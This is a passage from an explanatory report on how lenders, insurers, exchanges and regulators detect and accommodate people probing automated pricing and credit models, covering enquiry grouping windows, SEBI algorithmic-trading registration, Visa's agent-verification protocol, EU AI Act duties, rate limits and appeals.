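Credit scoring models have long had to distinguish shopping around from other repeated requests. Each time a lender requests someone's credit report, it creates an enquiry, and several enquiries can lower the person's score. But anyone who compares mortgages will create several. According to CFPB's *What kind of credit inquiry has no effect on my credit score?*, scoring models generally treat enquiries for the same type of loan as one if they fall within 14 to 45 days of each other. The most common models also ignore student, car and mortgage loan enquiries made in the 30 days before the score is calculated.

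Suppose someone applies to mortgage lenders on days 1, 5, 10, 30 and 40, and another lender checks their score on day 100. With a 45-day window, the five applications count as one enquiry. With a 14-day window, the first three count as one enquiry and the last two count as a second.

The company behind the FICO score, which many US lenders use, explains in FICO's *A Better Way to Treat Inquiries* how it chose 45 days. It compared windows of 14, 21, 30, 45, 60 and 90 days and measured how well the resulting count separated good borrowers from bad ones. The measure was information value, which is usually defined as

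IV = Σ (*gᵢ* − *bᵢ*) ln(*gᵢ*/*bᵢ*),

where *gᵢ* is the share of good borrowers with *i* enquiries and *bᵢ* is the share of bad borrowers with that number. It is zero if the two groups have the same pattern of enquiries. A window that is too short makes it harder to tell them apart, because it counts one careful search several times.

The 45-day window predicted risk better than the old 14-day one, and longer windows added little. The 45-day window worked best for the roughly 70% of people with clean credit records. People with past credit problems might have benefited from a longer window, perhaps because they need more time to find a lender. FICO used the same window for everyone because separate windows would have been impractical and confusing.

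FICO groups enquiries only for mortgages, car loans and student loans. myFICO explains that someone who makes several mortgage enquiries in a short time is probably looking for one home loan, whereas someone who applies for several credit cards may want them all. FICO groups each type of loan separately, so a person looking for a car loan and a mortgage at the same time is counted as making two enquiries.

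An insurer could use the same idea to count all quotes for one car and one start date as a single search, which would help customers who correct a spelling mistake or try several levels of excess. Grouping would also help a prober who works quickly, because the six applications needed to find an income cutoff would fit easily within the window. A lender can judge credit risk from the grouped count, but it still needs the separate applications to look for probing.

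FICO could compare windows because it later learned which borrowers had repaid their loans. An insurer has so few confirmed cases of probing that it can't choose the best window in a similar way.

Many lenders also offer soft searches, which estimate whether a customer would qualify without affecting their credit score. These let honest borrowers compare loans without worrying about the number of enquiries, but they also remove a possible deterrent to probing. A lender can reduce the risk by giving only a rough answer, such as "likely to qualify", and saving the exact decision for a full application.

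### Registering trading programs

Stock exchanges receive huge numbers of orders from honest automated traders. EU law requires exchanges to be able to limit how many unexecuted orders a member sends relative to its trades. A member that sends 100 orders for each trade may be testing how others react, but market makers also cancel many orders because they keep updating their prices. Such a limit probably wouldn't have stopped the Norwegian traders, since their small purchases were real trades.

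SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from India's market regulator, requires private investors who write their own trading programs to register them only if the programs send orders above a set rate. Tiwari (2025) reports that the threshold is ten orders per second. Investors register with the exchange through their broker, and only they and their close family may use a registered program. After several postponements, SEBI (2025) set 1 April 2026 as the date from which the rules apply to all brokers.

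Slower programs don't need individual registration, but the exchange can still trace their orders. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), the National Stock Exchange (NSE) treats every order a client sends through an API (a connection between programs) as algorithmic. Even orders below the threshold carry a standard tag. SEBI also requires brokers to give each client an individual access key, use two-step login, and accept connections only from approved, fixed internet addresses. If a program malfunctions, the exchange can use a "kill switch" to stop the program's orders.

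The exchange recently tightened these rules, as Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported. According to Akila News' Gujarati report *શેરબજારમાં અલ્ગો ટ્રેડિંગના નિયમો બદલાયા* (2026), the exchange told brokers on 20 November 2026 to give fixed-address access only to private investors who write their own programs. Customers of companies that sell ready-made programs can't have it. Those programs have to run on the broker's servers, where the broker has more control.

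The threshold would do little to stop probing. A program can send ten orders per second through a trading day of six and a quarter hours, or 225,000 orders, without having to register, and the Norwegian traders learned what they needed from a few. The tags and access keys are more useful because they let an exchange connect orders from the same person. An insurer could give every comparison site and broker its own key, then ask only the heaviest users for details of their business.

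Registration may require honest traders to disclose strategies they have spent years developing. SEBI told exchanges to protect these strategies through measures such as confidentiality agreements and encrypted submissions. It also set stricter rules for companies that sell "black box" programs, whose logic users can't see. These companies must register as research analysts, keep a detailed report on each program, and register it again if they change its logic.

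### Shopping agents that identify themselves

AI agents that shop for people could add a lot of honest automated traffic. An agent might compare hundreds of prices for one customer, and thousands of customers might use the same agent. A shop that blocks all automated visitors would turn these customers away.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants check an agent's identity and intent in real time. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes fields for verifying identity, as well as time-based checks to prevent the theft of login details. The protocol also sends data to Visa's fraud models. Systems of this kind commonly use digital signatures. The agent signs each request with a secret key, and the merchant checks the signature with a matching public key. A time limit on each signature makes it harder for someone to resend a copied request.

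Merchants have reason to want such checks. Visa saw 25% more malicious bot transactions over six months, and 40% more in the United States. But Visa doesn't report how often the protocol wrongly rejects honest agents, and a small developer's agent could look suspicious just because it doesn't support the protocol.

Knowing which agent sent a request also doesn't show what the agent's user wants. Someone could tell a well-known shopping agent to request insurance quotes for 50 slightly different drivers, and each request would carry a valid signature. The insurer would need a separate identifier for each user to notice that the requests came from one person. Otherwise, it would see only a popular agent sending many requests, which is normal.

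### Duties to protect and to explain

Financial firms have legal duties to protect their models and to explain their decisions. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to confidentiality attacks and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Model extraction would probably count as a confidentiality attack, although the article doesn't name it.

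The Act's high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but not those that price car insurance or detect fraud. The version adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for the duties for high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Article 15 doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate, so a lender could try to comply either with strict limits that lock out brokers or with a system that registers brokers and lets them work.

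Financial supervisors are developing their own AI rules. Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reports that SEBI is preparing AI guidelines for capital markets. The article also discusses who should be responsible when automated advice causes losses.

The duty to explain a refusal differs between countries. US lenders who give reasons need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to the official commentary on the rule. A lender can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. So an honest applicant who wants to know what to change learns as little from the notice as a prober does.

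The EU's Court of Justice expects more. In C-203/22, a case about an Austrian phone contract, it suggested that a company might meet its duty by telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can reveal a lot about a simple model. For high-risk systems, Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* illustrates with a refused bank loan.

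The court also ruled that a company can't decide for itself to withhold information as a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. That way, an independent body can check an explanation without showing every detail to a customer who may be probing the model.

EU data protection law also lets a company refuse or charge for clearly excessive requests, particularly repetitive ones, but the company has to prove that they are excessive. This rule gives it some protection from one person who asks for hundreds of explanations, but not from a group of 100 people who each ask once.

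### What a prober learns from the accommodations

Registration works best when the firm can verify what the user does. An insurance broker has a licence and a record of sales, and a university researcher has an employer who can confirm the project. The firm can then raise their limits without raising everyone's.

An audit that relies entirely on registered access lets the firm behave well only for the auditor. A regulator could send some queries through ordinary accounts without warning and compare the results. Repeated identical queries, like those in the Italian audit, would show how much difference to expect by chance. The firm would have to accept that some of the traffic it finds suspicious may come from its regulator.

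A firm can also start with a mild response and escalate only if the behaviour continues. It might show a CAPTCHA first, then slow the account down, and finally ask for proof of identity. But if the CAPTCHA appears after a fixed number of queries, a prober can count them and then stay just below that number.

Changing the limit at random makes it harder for probers to stay just under it. If an insurer picks a new limit between 20 and 40 quotes for each account every day, a prober who wants to be sure of never triggering it can request no more than 20. An honest customer who requests 30 quotes will see a CAPTCHA on some days but not others. That is tolerable for a CAPTCHA, but closing accounts on the same basis would be unfair.

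If a firm limits an account, it should tell the customer what to do next. A message such as "We have paused online quotes because of the number of recent requests; please send a copy of your licence to continue" would let an honest driver carry on without revealing the request limit or which changes looked suspicious. A prober would still learn that the firm had noticed something, but the missing quotes would have shown that anyway. Secretly giving worse answers would hide the detection for longer, but it would carry the risk to honest customers described earlier.

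An appeal gives a prober little help if the reviewer asks for evidence and doesn't reveal the detector's rules. Appeals can also help the firm measure its mistakes. In the earlier example of an insurer with a million accounts, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flagged 1,000 honest customers and 95 probers. If 200 of the honest customers appealed successfully, the insurer would know that at least 18% of its flags were wrong. The true figure would be 91%, but most of the wrongly flagged customers never appealed. The insurer could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of the flagged accounts that had not appealed.
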